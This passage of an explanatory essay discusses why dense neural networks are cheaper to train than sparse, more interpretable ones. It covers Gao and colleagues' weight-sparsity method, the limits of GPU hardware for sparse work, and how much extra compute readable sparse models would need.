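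At every model size from 50 million to 5 billion weights, switching off a module had nearly the same effect as leaving its subject out of the training data. The gap between models with and without a subject grew with size.

These methods separate only what someone has labelled in advance. They put knowledge of biology in a known place, but a fact about cells may still be spread over all 64 reserved neurons in every layer, and each of those neurons may help store many facts. Weight sparsity separates individual connections without labels, which helps explain why it is so much less efficient.

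### Why dense networks are cheaper to train

Many regularities in the world have a sparse structure. For example, a few objects and their interactions explain most of what changes in a video. This may be a reason to give a network the same structure, but finding the right connections is hard.

If only 1,000 weights in a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix may be non-zero, there are about $10^{3432}$ ways to choose their positions. Gradient descent can't search these choices directly, because a connection is either present or absent, with no small step between the two. If every connection is present and its strength can vary, each weight has a slope that shows whether to raise or lower it, so gradient descent can adjust all million weights at once. This is an ordinary dense network, so dense weights may be needed to make the search manageable, even if the best solution is sparse.

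The method of Gao and colleagues fits this argument. They found that training worked much better when they started with a dense network and removed weights gradually, and they kept computing gradients for weights at zero. Their final models are sparse, but they still searched for the right connections in a dense network, as with lottery tickets.

The structure of the data may also be only partly sparse. A few strong causes can explain most of the data while many weaker ones explain the rest, as with the rare words and facts in a collection of text. A network that keeps only the main connections then loses some of this detail, and its error is higher as a result. This may be one reason sparser models were less capable, although worse optimisation could have the same effect.

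Hardware adds to the advantage, because graphics processors, the chips that train most networks, are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers. According to Gao and colleagues, Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 989 trillion operations per second in its circuits for such blocks and about 60 trillion in all its other circuits. Multiplications with scattered non-zero weights usually can't use the faster circuits, so they run at about a sixteenth of the speed.

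By that ratio alone, skipping the zeros should save time when fewer than about 6% of the weights are non-zero, but in the researchers' tests it did so only below 1%. Scattered weights are also slower to fetch from memory, because the chip moves data in blocks that would consist mostly of zeros. The chips support one regular pattern, with at least two zeros in every four weights, but it can at most double the speed and usually gained less in these tests.

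The current method also computes the gradient of every weight, including those at zero, to decide which weights to keep. Training a model with one non-zero weight in 1,000 therefore takes far more than a thousandth of the compute needed to train a dense model of the same width.

A chip designed for sparse networks would narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues argue that it couldn't close it. Such a chip would need wiring to carry any weight to any arithmetic circuit, and that wiring would take up space that a dense chip can use for more arithmetic.

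### The sense in which compute is too little

These arguments explain why engineers train dense networks, but they concern the compute needed to find and run a sparse one, so they don't show that a capable network has to be diffuse. At small scale, gradient descent can find sparse networks that match dense ones, provided that the training rule forces weights to zero and the engineer uses a much larger network. More efficient search methods or different chips would change how much compute this takes.

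noosphr's phrase "little compute" is right in this sense. For small models, 100 to 1,000 times as much compute can buy similar ability with much less diffuse weights. Whether the same holds for large language models is unknown, since no one has trained a readable sparse model anywhere near their size.

But the extra compute has to go toward a different kind of training, because training a wider dense network or using more text doesn't make the weights sparse. With 1,000 times today's budget, a developer could perhaps train a sparse version of today's model, but could also train a far more capable dense one. Developers who want the most capable model they can afford will therefore choose dense weights at any budget, as long as sparse weights need this much more compute.
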